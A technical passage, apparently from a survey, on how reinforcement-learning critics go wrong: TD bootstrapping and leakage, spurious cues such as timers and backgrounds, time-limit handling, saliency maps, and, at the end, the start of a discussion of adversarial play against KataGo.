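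Another approach is to change the update itself. Baird's residual method also accounts for how changing the weights moves the target. In the two-state example it multiplies w by 0.904 per update, so w shrinks to 0. In a random environment, however, the squared error from a single recorded step includes the variance of the next state's value, as Kang explains, so minimising it can lead to the wrong values. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, reweight the updates to make off-policy linear TD learning stable. They give more weight to states whose estimates other targets rely on, such as B, but this can't help if B never appears in the data.

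According to the review in *Value Bonuses*, gradient TD methods converge off-policy even with nonlinear critics, but there is no known proof that they reach the best solution with neural networks. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) keeps ordinary TD learning and restricts the environment instead. It requires the behavior and target policies to produce reversible movement, meaning that in the long run the agent moves between any two states equally often in each direction. It also sets a condition on the discount. Wandering at random in a closed corridor is reversible, but walking straight to a coin is not.

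### Comparing a reading with the largest possible return

A reading can fail one test without a single run of the agent. If no reward exceeds r_max, the return is at most

r_max + γr_max + γ²r_max + … = r_max/(1 − γ).

For rewards up to 1 and a discount of 0.99, the upper limit is 100. The same formula with the smallest possible reward gives the lower limit. The rewards have to be the ones the critic trained on, as in a comparison with measured returns. For tasks without a discount, the upper limit is the largest total reward possible in an episode.

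An estimate outside these limits is certainly wrong as a forecast, but the agent may still act well. The tester should check all the actions in many states, including actions the agent would not choose, because the actions share network weights and an impossible value for one makes the others less trustworthy. If training logs exist, the tester should also check the largest absolute value over time, since a test on the finished agent would miss values that rose to a million and came back down. The logs also help to find the cause. Overestimation from the maximum tends to level off when the added bias stays constant, while the feedback in the two-state example makes the error grow exponentially.

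An estimate can pass this test and still be far too high, because the limit assumes the largest reward at every step. In a game that gives a reward of 1 every hundred steps, the highest true value at a discount of 0.99 is about 1.58. An estimate of 60 would be nearly forty times too high but still below the limit of 100. Knowledge of the task can tighten the limit. The formula gives 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 for the corridor, but no return there can exceed 10 because there is only one coin. An estimate of 50 would pass the general test and fail the tighter one. The critic that returned 8.2 at twenty steps from the coin, where the true value is 1.35, would pass both.

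Some critics pass this check because of how they are built, even when their estimates are wrong. The truncated critic in the two-state example valued A at 99, just inside the limit of 100, when the true value was 0. A game-playing network that outputs a probability of winning always stays between 0 and 1, so it passes even when it outputs 0.99 in a lost position.

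## How learning from its own predictions shapes values in unseen states

Unlike Monte Carlo training, bootstrapping copies errors from one state's value estimate to another's, so it can make a critic wrong even when its estimates stay bounded and converge. The choice between the two methods also affects value estimates for states the agent never visited, because it changes how much a network's learning in one state carries over to others.

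### A mistake at a wall

Suppose a second corridor, with no coin, runs up to the first one from below and ends at a wall. The cell directly behind the wall is one step from the coin and is worth 10. In the second corridor the agent always walks towards the wall, where the episode ends without a reward, so every cell there is worth 0. The critic's input is the agent's position, which is nearly the same on either side of the wall. A network with little data there, or too few units to represent a sudden change in value, blurs the values of the two cells. Say it returns 8 for the cell by the coin and 2 for the last cell of the empty corridor.

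With Monte Carlo training, every cell in the empty corridor has a target of 0, because no run from there earned anything. The error stays near the jump in value that the network can't fit. With TD training, the cell behind one estimated at 2 gets a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the cell before that gets 1.62, and ten cells back the estimate is still 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70. At a discount of 0.99 it would be 1.81. On the coin's side the estimates are too low, so the cell two steps from the coin gets a target of 7.2 instead of 9.

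This error shows up only when the estimates are compared with measured returns, because neighbouring estimates are consistent with each other. Since 1.62 is exactly 0.9 × 1.8, the gap between estimate and target is 0 in every cell of the empty corridor except the last, and the training loss looks good.

Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) call this leakage propagation in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*. They simulated an agent that moves at random on flat maps with walls and reward zones, with a discount of 0.99. They trained each critic on 100 runs and compared its estimates with the average return of 1,000 runs from each point on a grid. The data came from the policy under evaluation, so the errors did not come from off-policy learning. Monte Carlo errors stayed close to the walls, while TD errors covered whole regions. On an S-shaped map, TD overestimated the middle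 passage, where true values are near 0. On a map with two sealed rooms and a reward in only one, TD gave positive values to the room where the agent can never earn a reward and seemed to underestimate the other.

They also solve a simple case exactly. An agent steps away from the wall with probability p and towards it with probability q = 1 − p, where p is below ½. All true values are 0, but the estimate at the wall is stuck at α. TD then converges to α × rˢ at s steps from the wall, where

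r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ).

With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, r is 0.73, and an error of 2 shrinks to 0.09 after ten steps. With γ = 0.99, r is 0.96 and the error is still 1.27. As γ approaches 1, r does too, and the whole region takes on the wrong value.

Penedones and colleagues use a result by Yann Ollivier to explain why TD reaches this solution. When movement is reversible, TD minimises the error in the differences between consecutive states' values, with weight γ, plus the error in the values themselves, with weight 1 − γ. At a discount of 0.99, the differences get 99% of the weight. A region that is flat at the wrong level has no error in its differences, so TD does little to correct it.

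Leakage requires two states that look alike but have very different values. A sudden drop in value when the agent takes a coin doesn't cause leakage if the scene looks different afterward. Penedones and colleagues therefore tried changing the critic's input. A hand-made transformation that used the map to separate points on opposite sides of a wall greatly reduced TD's error. Without the map, they trained a classifier to predict how far apart in time two states were and used its internal representation as the input, which helped less. Using the agent's average discounted future position as the representation also helped, but they had to learn it from Monte Carlo targets because TD would have leaked there too. They don't claim that these fixes carry over to complex inputs such as images.

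### Whether an update in one state helps another

A network blurs values across a wall by the same sharing of weights that lets it give sensible values for unseen states. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure this sharing with gradients. The gradient of a state's loss is the change in the weights that would raise that loss fastest. Interference between states x and y is the inner product of their gradients:

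ρ = ∇J(x) · ∇J(y).

If ρ is positive, a small training step on x also reduces the loss at y. If it is negative, the step increases the loss at y. In a table, it is 0 for any two different states. For a TD critic,

ρ = δ(x) δ(y) × ∇V(x) · ∇V(y),

where δ is the TD error, the gap between an estimate and its target. The product of the two ∇V terms, which they call function interference, measures how much raising the estimate at x also raises it at y. It is usually positive for neighbouring states, so whether an update on one helps the other depends on whether their TD errors have the same sign.

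An update that moves several estimates together can improve some and worsen others if their TD errors differ in sign. On a path with no rewards and no discount, each state's target is the next state's estimate. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each target is 1 above its estimate, so raising all the estimates together improves every one. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the TD errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so moving all the estimates together makes about half of them worse.

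One study compared TD with supervised learning by training image classifiers, and Double DQN agents on a game made from the same images. In the game, the agent starts with a small window at the centre of an image and can either move the window to uncover more or name a class. The study varied the number of training images and the network size, and measured the generalisation gap, which is the drop in performance from training images to new ones. Classifiers with less function interference had smaller gaps, with a correlation above 0.9 over all runs. TD agents showed the reverse once they had enough data, as those with less interference tended to have larger gaps than others trained on the same number of images. This fits a network that memorises each state separately, like a table.

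However, the correlation for TD agents was weak across all training-set sizes combined, and two ordinary regression tasks showed a similarly weak negative correlation. Part of the difference between TD agents and classifiers may therefore come from predicting numbers instead of classes.

Their experiments on three Atari games are more informative about bootstrapping. They trained networks on a record of an expert agent's play and measured how much each update reduced the TD loss at states up to 30 steps earlier or later. When the targets were the measured returns or the expert network's own values, an update also reduced the loss at nearby states, especially those within ten steps. One-step targets computed from the expert's finished network worked about as well as its values. When the network computed targets from its own changing estimates, the benefit was less than a tenth as large and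 faded faster with distance. So the problem came from inaccurate targets that changed as the network learned, rather than from one-step targets themselves.

Relying less on bootstrapping also helped. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, the gradients of neighbouring states became more alike as λ in TD(λ) approached 1, where the method bootstraps less. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanism.

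### Why early training matters

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) explains part of the mechanism by the order in which TD corrects errors. Suppose an agent walks forever around a loop with an even number of cells, with a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. If every estimate is 1 too high, every target is 0.9 too high. The TD error has magnitude 0.1, so one round of updates removes 1% of the overestimate. If the estimates are alternately 1 too high and 1 too low, each target is wrong by 0.9 in the opposite direction from the estimate it updates. The TD error has magnitude 1.9, so one round removes 19% of the estimation error. Monte Carlo training removes 10% in both cases.

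More generally, they split the error into patterns over the states. Under TD, each pattern shrinks in proportion to

exp(−t(1 − γμ)),

where t is training time and μ measures how smooth the pattern is, from 1 for a constant to −1 for one that flips at every step. Under Monte Carlo training, every pattern shrinks as exp(−t). TD thus learns sharp differences between successive states quickly and the overall level slowly. At a discount of 0.99, the alternating pattern shrinks 199 times as fast as the constant one.

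A network can most usefully extend the smooth part of the value function to new states, but temporal-difference (TD) learning captures that part last. Early in training, the network fits non-smooth, inaccurate targets, which can have a lasting effect. In one experiment, Lyle and colleagues trained networks first on rapidly varying functions and then on a true value function, and the networks interpolated badly between the training states.

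Their analysis also gives a formula for value estimates in states that training never updates. Such an estimate changes only through the TD errors of updated states, each weighted by how strongly the network links that state to the one being estimated. If those links are close to zero, the estimate stays near its initial random value and reflects almost nothing the agent learned. Strong links can destabilise training if the estimate also enters some targets, as in the earlier two-state example.

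The update rank measures how closely a network links the values of different states. To calculate it, researchers make one update for each of many transitions, record how every state's value changes, and find the approximate rank of the resulting matrix. In a table, each update changes one value, so the matrix has full rank. If a single weight determined all the values, the rank would be 1. A high update rank therefore indicates memorising. In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank rose well above that of a randomly initialised network. It stayed low in games where the agent found no reward, as the theory predicts for a value function without sharp changes.

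They also ran experiments on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels, so an agent can train on some levels and then face others. One method keeps the actor and the critic in separate networks. In every game, at least early in training, its critic had a clearly higher update rank than the networks that also trained on the policy's objective.

One remedy is to train a new network to copy the finished one, so the new network never trains on the early targets. Copies of Atari agents changed their actions less than the originals did when experimenters added noise to the input. On Procgen, copies of PPO policies scored significantly better on unseen levels in five games. These tests measured behaviour rather than value estimates, and a copied critic would also learn the errors in the original's estimates, including any leakage.

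### Critics trained on many levels

If a critic memorises, we might expect training on more levels to help, since it would then see more varied states. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the critic shared less between states as the number of levels grew. Their measure, stiffness, is interference divided by the lengths of the two gradients:

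stiffness(s, s′) = ∇J(s) · ∇J(s′) / (|∇J(s)| |∇J(s′)|).

The cosine similarity between two states' gradients is 1 when their updates would move the weights in the same direction, 0 when the updates are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. Unlike interference, it doesn't depend on the size of the gradients.

"Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" trained agents for 8 million steps on 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 levels of each Procgen game, using PPG, a variant of PPO with separate policy and critic networks. It measured the critic's stiffness, which is how closely the gradients at two states align, averaged over all pairs in samples of 16,384 states. In most games, stiffness fell as the number of levels grew. The paper's explanation is that the critic relies more on memorising because it gets less data about each level, falling from 8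 million steps with one level to about 40,000 per level with 200.

This is plausible, but stiffness could also fall simply because, with more levels, more of the pairs come from levels that look different. The gradients for such pairs may be less alike even in a critic that generalises well within each level. The experiment also does not isolate bootstrapping, because the critic's targets blended returns over many steps (λ = 0.95).

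Moon and colleagues then delayed the critic's training. In their method, DCPG, the policy trains on each new batch of data while a penalty discourages changes in the critic's outputs. After 32 such rounds, the critic trains on the data from all of them. In 12 of the 16 games, DCPG had higher stiffness than PPG at every number of training levels. After 25 million steps on 200 levels, its average score on unseen levels was 184.5% of PPO's, compared with 160.3% for PPG. DCPG also uses one network for both policy and critic, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

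Delaying the critic also made it underestimate the returns from the starting states of training levels early in training, because it lagged behind an improving policy. In most games it caught up later. Two other remedies, a lower discount and a penalty on large estimates, also improved scores, but their critics were still biased at the end of training. Moon and colleagues compared estimates with returns only on training levels, so their results don't show that these remedies make the critic accurate on new levels.

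### Joining routes that no run completed

Bootstrapping has an advantage when useful experience is spread over several runs. Suppose two corridors meet at a junction. Ten recorded runs start one step west of the junction, turn north at the junction, and earn no reward. Ten others start in the south, turn east at the junction, and take a coin on the second step after the junction. No run goes from west to east.

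Monte Carlo training gives the western cell a value of 0, the average return of the runs that began there. Q-learning gives turning east at the junction a value of 9, so it gives the western cell 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is correct for an agent that turns east. TD evaluation of the recorded behaviour gives the junction 4.5, the average of 9 and 0, and the western cell 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The western cell's value is correct if the agent chooses its turn at random, but not if it turns north whenever it comes from the west, because TD treats the junction as the same state however the agent reached it. Penedones and colleagues quote the general rule that, for tables trained on a fixed dataset, Monte Carlo training fits the recorded returns best, while TD finds the exact values for the most likely model of the environment given the data.

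Combining parts of separate runs in this way is called stitching. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that two runs in a large environment rarely pass through exactly the same state, so the network has to recognise when two different states are similar enough to join. They tested when this works, using a grid where an agent carries boxes to target positions.

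In one task, the agent trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The parts of this route meet at states seen in training. With one box, DQN, which uses TD, succeeded almost every time, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, even DQN's success rate fell to 0%. Agents often moved one box ahead of the others, which produced arrangements absent from the training data. DQN and the Monte Carlo methods are different algorithms, so bootstrapping may not explain all of DQN's advantage with one box.

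In another task, one of three boxes was already on its target during training, and in the test the agent had to move all three. Every arrangement had appeared in training, but not with that goal. Most Monte Carlo methods generalised nearly as well as TD, although no part of their training explicitly joins runs. They probably did so because the network represented similar states in similar ways. The Monte Carlo version of DQN did poorly, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute to weak exploration. A much larger critic narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method, and critic size mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo.

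Bengio and colleagues found that larger networks share less between states under TD. This doesn't directly conflict with the result from Bortkiewicz and colleagues, who measured success rates on new tasks rather than gradients or the accuracy of the values. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also used layer normalisation, which limits the instability of TD, and they note that their tasks were simple, with a small set of actions.

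### When each method gives better values

TD has another advantage in states that appear only once or twice in the data. In the earlier trapdoor example, a cell had an average return of 5.6 over 100 runs. A third of those runs earned nothing, and the rest earned about 8.5. Suppose a side cell leads into that cell, and the data contain only one run from the side cell. Monte Carlo training gives the side cell a value of either 0 or 7.65, depending on that run. TD gives it 0.9 × 5.6 = 5.0 because it uses all 100 runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same advantage in Richard Sutton's original TD experiment, a random walk over five states, where TD needed less data than Monte Carlo learning.

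A robotics result follows the same pattern. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model to estimate a robot's chance of completing a task and compares TD and Monte Carlo targets on a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. The TD estimates tracked progress during a run substantially better. Monte Carlo targets label every step of a successful run "success", and the model trained on them gave high values throughout, even at early steps when the outcome was still uncertain. Li and colleagues found similarly flat estimates in language-model critics trained on final results. However, an estimate that rises steadily during a successful run can still be wrong about the probability at each step.

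The evidence therefore favours TD when data are few, outcomes are noisy, or the best route joins parts of different runs at familiar states. Monte Carlo training is safer when states that look alike have very different values, especially with a discount near 1. Neither method corrects the values of actions missing from the data, which is why the passive copies that Ostrovski and colleagues trained collapsed under both.

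Retraining the critic with TD(λ) at several values of λ can help find the source of a doubtful value. If the estimate in the sealed corridor falls towards 0 as λ approaches 1, leakage is the likely cause. But the estimate of 8.1 west of the junction would also fall to 0, even though it is correct for an agent that turns east. Test runs from the doubtful state can distinguish these cases.

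## Values that rest on scores, timers and backgrounds

A critic has a high training error if it gives similar values to states that look alike but differ in value, as at the wall between the two corridors. Training therefore favours using any input feature that distinguishes such states, whether or not it affects the reward. On a game screen, this could be a timer, the score or the background colour. A feature that is correlated with reward in training but doesn't cause it is a spurious cue. A critic that relies on one can be right about every training state but wrong about new states where that correlation no longer holds.

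### Why a critic has more use for a clock than an actor does

The return depends on how long the agent will take to reach a reward, but the best action often doesn't. In the corridor the agent should step right from every cell, so an actor doesn't need any information from the screen. The critic has to output 6.56 at five steps from the coin and 10 at one step, so it needs information about the remaining distance.

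Suppose the corridor has a timer on its wall, and every training run starts five steps from the coin and goes straight there. After t steps the agent is d = 5 − t steps away, so the timer gives the distance exactly. A critic can compute the value from d, from 5 − t, or from any mixture αd + (1 − α)(5 − t) with zero training error. Their estimates differ only outside the training data. If the agent starts twenty steps away with the timer at 0, a critic that uses only the timer returns 6.56, but the true value is 1.35. If something holds the agent in place for its first four steps, the same critic's estimate rises from 6.56 to 10 although the agent is no closer to the coin.

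### Two Ninja levels

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the Procgen game Ninja, where the only reward is 10 for reaching the goal. Two levels, one with a black background and one with a blue background, start with the agent, bombs and platform in the same places, and the correct move in both is to go right. A PPO agent finished the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, so with the paper's discount of 0.999, the opening scenes are worth about 9.77 and 9.52.

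The agent sees only part of the level, and only the decoration shows which level is longer. A critic that ignored the background could at best return 9.65 for both levels, with an error of about 0.13 each time. Using the colour removes that error. The PPO agent, which had trained on 200 levels, assigned a higher value to the opening of the black level. The background can also mark levels that the agent tends to fail, where the difference in value is much larger than 0.25. PPO's average score on Ninja's training levels was 7.3, which means it failed about a quarter of its runs.

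Raileanu and Fergus then plotted the estimates over a whole Ninja level. The true value rises almost in a straight line as the agent nears the goal, because a discount of 0.999 barely bends the curve. The estimates of the agent trained on 200 levels also rose almost in a straight line. Its critic was therefore using something on the screen that revealed the number of steps left. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. A steady rise is suspicious in Ninja because the end of the level is out of view, whereas in the corridor the correct values rise as the agent approaches a coin it can see.

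Two other measurements fit this explanation. In three games, the estimates for 200 opening scenes varied less as the number of training levels grew, as we should expect if the critic can't recognise each level. And in most games, agents trained on more levels ended with a higher value loss but scored better on unseen levels. A low training loss can therefore mean that the critic has memorised its levels. Moon and colleagues' finding that critics share less between states as levels are added is evidence against this explanation, but they tested at most 200 levels, the smallest number in this comparison.

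When policy and critic share a network, features the critic needs for counting steps can also influence the policy. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained two networks. In their method, DAAC, the policy network predicts the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour, and only the other network predicts values. The advantage is nearly the same in the two Ninja openings, so learning to predict it is less likely to make the policy network encode the background. Averaged over the 16 games, DAAC scored 131% of PPO's result on training levels and 162% on unseen ones. PPG, which still trains its policy network to predict values, did better on training levels (145%) and worse on unseen ones (152%). In CaveFlyer, however, DAAC scored slightly below PPO on unseen levels. A version with an added penalty, which discourages the policy network from encoding which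 of two frames came first, averaged 164% on unseen levels, too close to DAAC's result to count as a clear improvement.

Separating the networks protects the policy but doesn't repair the value estimate. The estimates from DAAC's critic still rose almost linearly through the level. Raileanu and Fergus describe them as accurate, but by their own argument no critic with a partial view can predict the length of a new level, so that accuracy depends on having seen the level before. In a new level, the critic may output the value it learned for a training level with a similar background.

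### A scoreboard that was enough to play by

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving further along the level. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the score and timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and textures, which scroll backward as the character runs forward.

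To test whether the scoreboard mattered, Song and colleagues trained agents that could see nothing else. These agents still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. In a level that unfolds the same way every time, the clock is enough to determine which button to press next. They then trained agents on the full image with the scoreboard blacked out. The average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are about two and three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40. Both scores remain far below 5,000, which suggests that the scoreboard explains only a small part of the agents' difficulty with new levels.

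This experiment measured how well policies played, not value outputs. The scoreboard should be at least as useful to a critic as to a policy, because only the critic has to predict progress, but this is an inference. Blacking out the cue during training also produces a different agent, so it can't show what an already trained critic relies on.

Song and colleagues use a simplified linear control task to show why training can leave a policy dependent on features specific to the training level. Each observation has two parts, one that encodes the state the same way in every level and one whose encoding is specific to the level. With a single training level, a policy that puts weight α on the first part and 1 − α on the second is optimal for every α, like the mixtures of distance and timer in the corridor. In a one-step version of the task, they prove that gradient descent can't remove the weight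 on the level-specific part.

### When training treats a time limit as an ending

Time is sometimes a valid cue. If an episode really ends after 1,000 steps, the time left affects the return, and a critic that isn't given the time can't be right at every step. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish this case from tasks that have no natural end, where researchers add a limit only to restart the agent from varied situations. Many training programs treat the last step as a true ending in both cases.

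Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, never falls, and receives the same input at every step. With a discount of 0.99 and no limit, its true value is always 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the program stops each run after 1,000 steps and treats that as an ending, the target is 1 at the last step and 1 + 0.99V at all the others. The critic can't tell these steps apart, so it settles where

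V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V,

which gives 91. With a limit of 50 steps it would settle at 33.6. If the limit is part of the task, the true value is 100 at the start, 63 with 100 steps left and 1 at the last step, so an estimate of 91 is nearly right early on and badly wrong near the end. Pardo and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained PPO to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps. The standard agent learned a constant estimate, while an agent that also received the remaining time learned the correct decline.

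The same confusion can make values too high. In a small grid, Pardo and colleagues gave rewards of 50 and 20 for reaching two goals, charged 1 per move, and ended each episode after three steps. A table without a clock sometimes copies a value from the next cell when no time remains to get there. Their formula for cells that aren't beside a goal is

v = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × v(next cell),

because a third of the moves fall on the last step. The cell beside the larger goal is worth 49, so the formula gives 31.3 at two moves from it, 19.7 at three and 12.0 at four. From four moves away the agent can't reach the goal in three steps and does best to stay put, so the true value there is 0.

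If the time limit is part of the task, the critic should receive the remaining time as an input. Otherwise, the target at the limit should be r + γV(s′), as at any other step. With this target, an agent trained only on 200-step runs learned to make a simulated one-legged robot hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found that it significantly improved results on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which often reach the limit. The paper reports that researchers often overlook or don't document how time limits are handled, so anyone interpreting a critic may have to check the training code.

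Without that code, a tester can let runs continue past the training limit. If the estimate is 91 and the measured return is 100, the limit is a likely cause of the error. The error may also grow during training, because agents reach the limit more often as they improve.

Pardo and colleagues suggest that agents without a clock often perform well partly because other inputs, such as the distance travelled, correlate with elapsed time. A critic that used distance as a substitute for the clock would return low values far along the track, even though the run ends there only because of the program's time limit.

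### What a saliency map leaves open

Saliency maps can suggest which cue a critic uses. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the image, run the network again and compute

S = ½ (V(original) − V(blurred))².

Repeating this for patches five pixels apart produces a map, and the patches with the largest S affect the estimate most. A separate map for the policy showed that the actor and critic generally depend on very different regions. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the actor's map centred on the ball and paddle, while the critic's highlighted the corner where the agent would break through the wall. A policy's map is therefore poor evidence of what a value estimate depends on. The square in the formula discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered the estimate.

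Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps. In 11 papers they found 46 claims based on saliency, of which 40 proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. They also point out that a blur or a grey mask creates images the game could never produce, so the network's output for them may mean little.

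In their own experiments, Atrey and colleagues edited the game instead. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's character. They changed the display in four ways: holding it fixed, counting down from 3,000, resetting it to 0 at intervals, and replacing it with random numbers. Every edit changed the reward the agent collected in its first 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers did the most harm. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but the score's saliency followed almost the same course whether an edit had little effect or got the agent killed. Correlations between changes in saliency and changes in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

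In Breakout, a bright spot over a gap in the bricks on a saliency map suggested that the agent was aiming for gaps. Such an agent should respond to a gap anywhere, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the spot's brightness varied with the gap's position.

### Editing one cue

A map can suggest a hypothesis, and editing the image can test it. In the Ninja example, the hypothesis is that a black background raises the estimate. The tester paints the blue background black in the opening scene of the long level, changes nothing else, and runs the critic again. If the estimate rises from 9.52 towards 9.77, it depends on the background. Painting the short level's background blue should then lower that level's estimate by a similar amount.

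Other edits are useful as controls, such as backgrounds from elsewhere in the game and a change of similar size to something that should not matter. If every edit moves the estimate by 0.25, the critic is probably reacting to unfamiliar images rather than to this cue. The edit must also leave the game's state unchanged. Setting a displayed clock to 10 while 500 steps remain changes only the cue. If the tester changes the game's real clock, the true value changes too, and a critic that responds may be correct.

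The last step is to compare the critic's readings with returns. A background has no effect on the rules of Ninja, but changing it can still change the true value, because the policy sees the same screen as the critic and may play differently. The tester therefore has to run the policy from both the original and edited states, keeping the edit in place throughout the edited run. If the returns agree and the readings differ, at least one reading is wrong, and the returns show which. If both change together, the critic may be correctly predicting that the cue will make the policy fail.

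If the agent finishes a level 73% of the time, this comparison takes roughly 2,000 runs from each version for a standard error of 0.1. The critic's output doesn't have this noise, so one edited image is enough to show that the estimate depends on the cue in that state.

Raileanu and Fergus ran the first part of this test on a larger scale. They took 1,000 images from 20 training levels, gave each image ten other backgrounds, and measured how much the outputs changed in three games. The value estimates of PPO and PPG generally changed more than the advantage estimates of DAAC. Advantages usually vary over a smaller range than values, so part of that difference could appear even if the networks relied equally on the background. They tested only the outputs that train the policy network, which leaves out DAAC's separate critic, and did not compare the estimates with returns.

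Comparing value estimates with returns can also miss a spurious cue if the reward comes from a learned model. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, train reward models on comparisons between runs. In some of their tasks, the agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water coincides with success, and the model may learn to reward still water anywhere. In one such task, agents trained with a standard reward model earned an average true return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five attempts, because some of the models had learned the wrong feature. A critic trained on one of those models could predict its rewards perfectly, so the tester has to measure returns using the true reward.

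### A CoinRun critic, feature by feature

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) applied much of this procedure to an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the agent dodges buzzsaws and enemies and collects a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only reward and the discount is 0.999, so the critic's output is close to the probability that the agent will finish the level. One network produces both the value and the policy.

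The researchers divided each estimate among the units of a hidden layer. If A is the layer's activations for an image and F is the part of the network that turns them into a value, each unit's share is its activation times the average slope of F with respect to that activation as all the activations grow from 0 to A. The shares can be positive or negative, and they add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference between the estimate and a fixed baseline. Grouping the units gave a few features that responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

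To find errors, researchers searched for steps where the outcome was much better or worse than the critic had predicted. At one step the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background beside a wall. At another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background. Each error lasted a single step and didn't change the agent's behaviour, but it would have misled anyone reading the estimate at that step.

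They then tested the features by editing the network instead of the image. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of 10,000 levels, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures to 32.20%, so the network must have other ways of detecting them that the feature didn't capture. These figures measure the policy. They support the labels on the features, which feed both the policy and the critic, but don't show that the critic's estimates are accurate.

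A negative share for an object doesn't necessarily mean that the critic treats it as dangerous. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Testers can't check either split in levels where the two always appear together. The shares also behaved strangely in frames with extreme outputs, such as the one with the false buzzsaw, and these are often the frames testers most want to explain.

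When Hilton and colleagues trained a model on only 100 levels, its features focused on irrelevant background objects. It finished 99.96% of its training levels but only about 63% of unseen ones, whereas models trained on 100,000 levels finished more than 99% of both. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as in Ninja. The researchers who scored the models' features were not supposed to know how many levels each model had trained on, but they could partly guess from how smooth the value curves were. Looking at the curve is therefore a quick first check, before making any maps or edits, in games where the agent can't see the end of the level.

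## Confidently wrong values in rare Go and chess positions

The CoinRun model trained on 100 levels failed when the levels changed. In Go, the rules and the board stay the same, and the best programs play better than any human. Their value estimates can still be badly wrong, because an opponent can steer the game into positions that rarely arise when a program trains against itself.

### What a Go program's win estimate predicts

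Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, studied KataGo, David Wu's open-source program, because it was the strongest one publicly available. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo trains by playing against itself, and the value head learns to predict the winner of each game from the positions in that game. These targets are final results with no discount, so errors can't spread through bootstrapping. An estimate of 0.91 means a 91% chance of winning if KataGo plays both sides. The true chance may differ against another opponent, though we expect a weaker opponent only to raise it.

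KataGo also searches before each move. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Despite the name, it doesn't play each continuation to the end of the game. Each step starts from the current position and moves down the tree, going from a position x to the next move c with the highest

V̄(c) + α π(c) √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

Here V̄(c) is the average of the network's value estimates over all positions in the tree after c, π(c) is the policy head's probability for c, S is the number of positions in the tree from a given point on, and α sets how much the search explores. For the opponent's moves, the search picks the move with the lowest V̄(c) minus the same bonus. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and the network evaluates it. If the game is over, the search uses the real result instead of an estimate.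 Each of these steps is one visit, and after the last one KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

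Most Go groups look like a branching chain, but a cyclic group closes into a ring, usually with some enemy stones inside. If the enemy also surrounds the ring from outside, the two sides enter a capturing race, each trying to fill the other's liberties first. The ring's owner can normally win this race easily by capturing the few stones inside.

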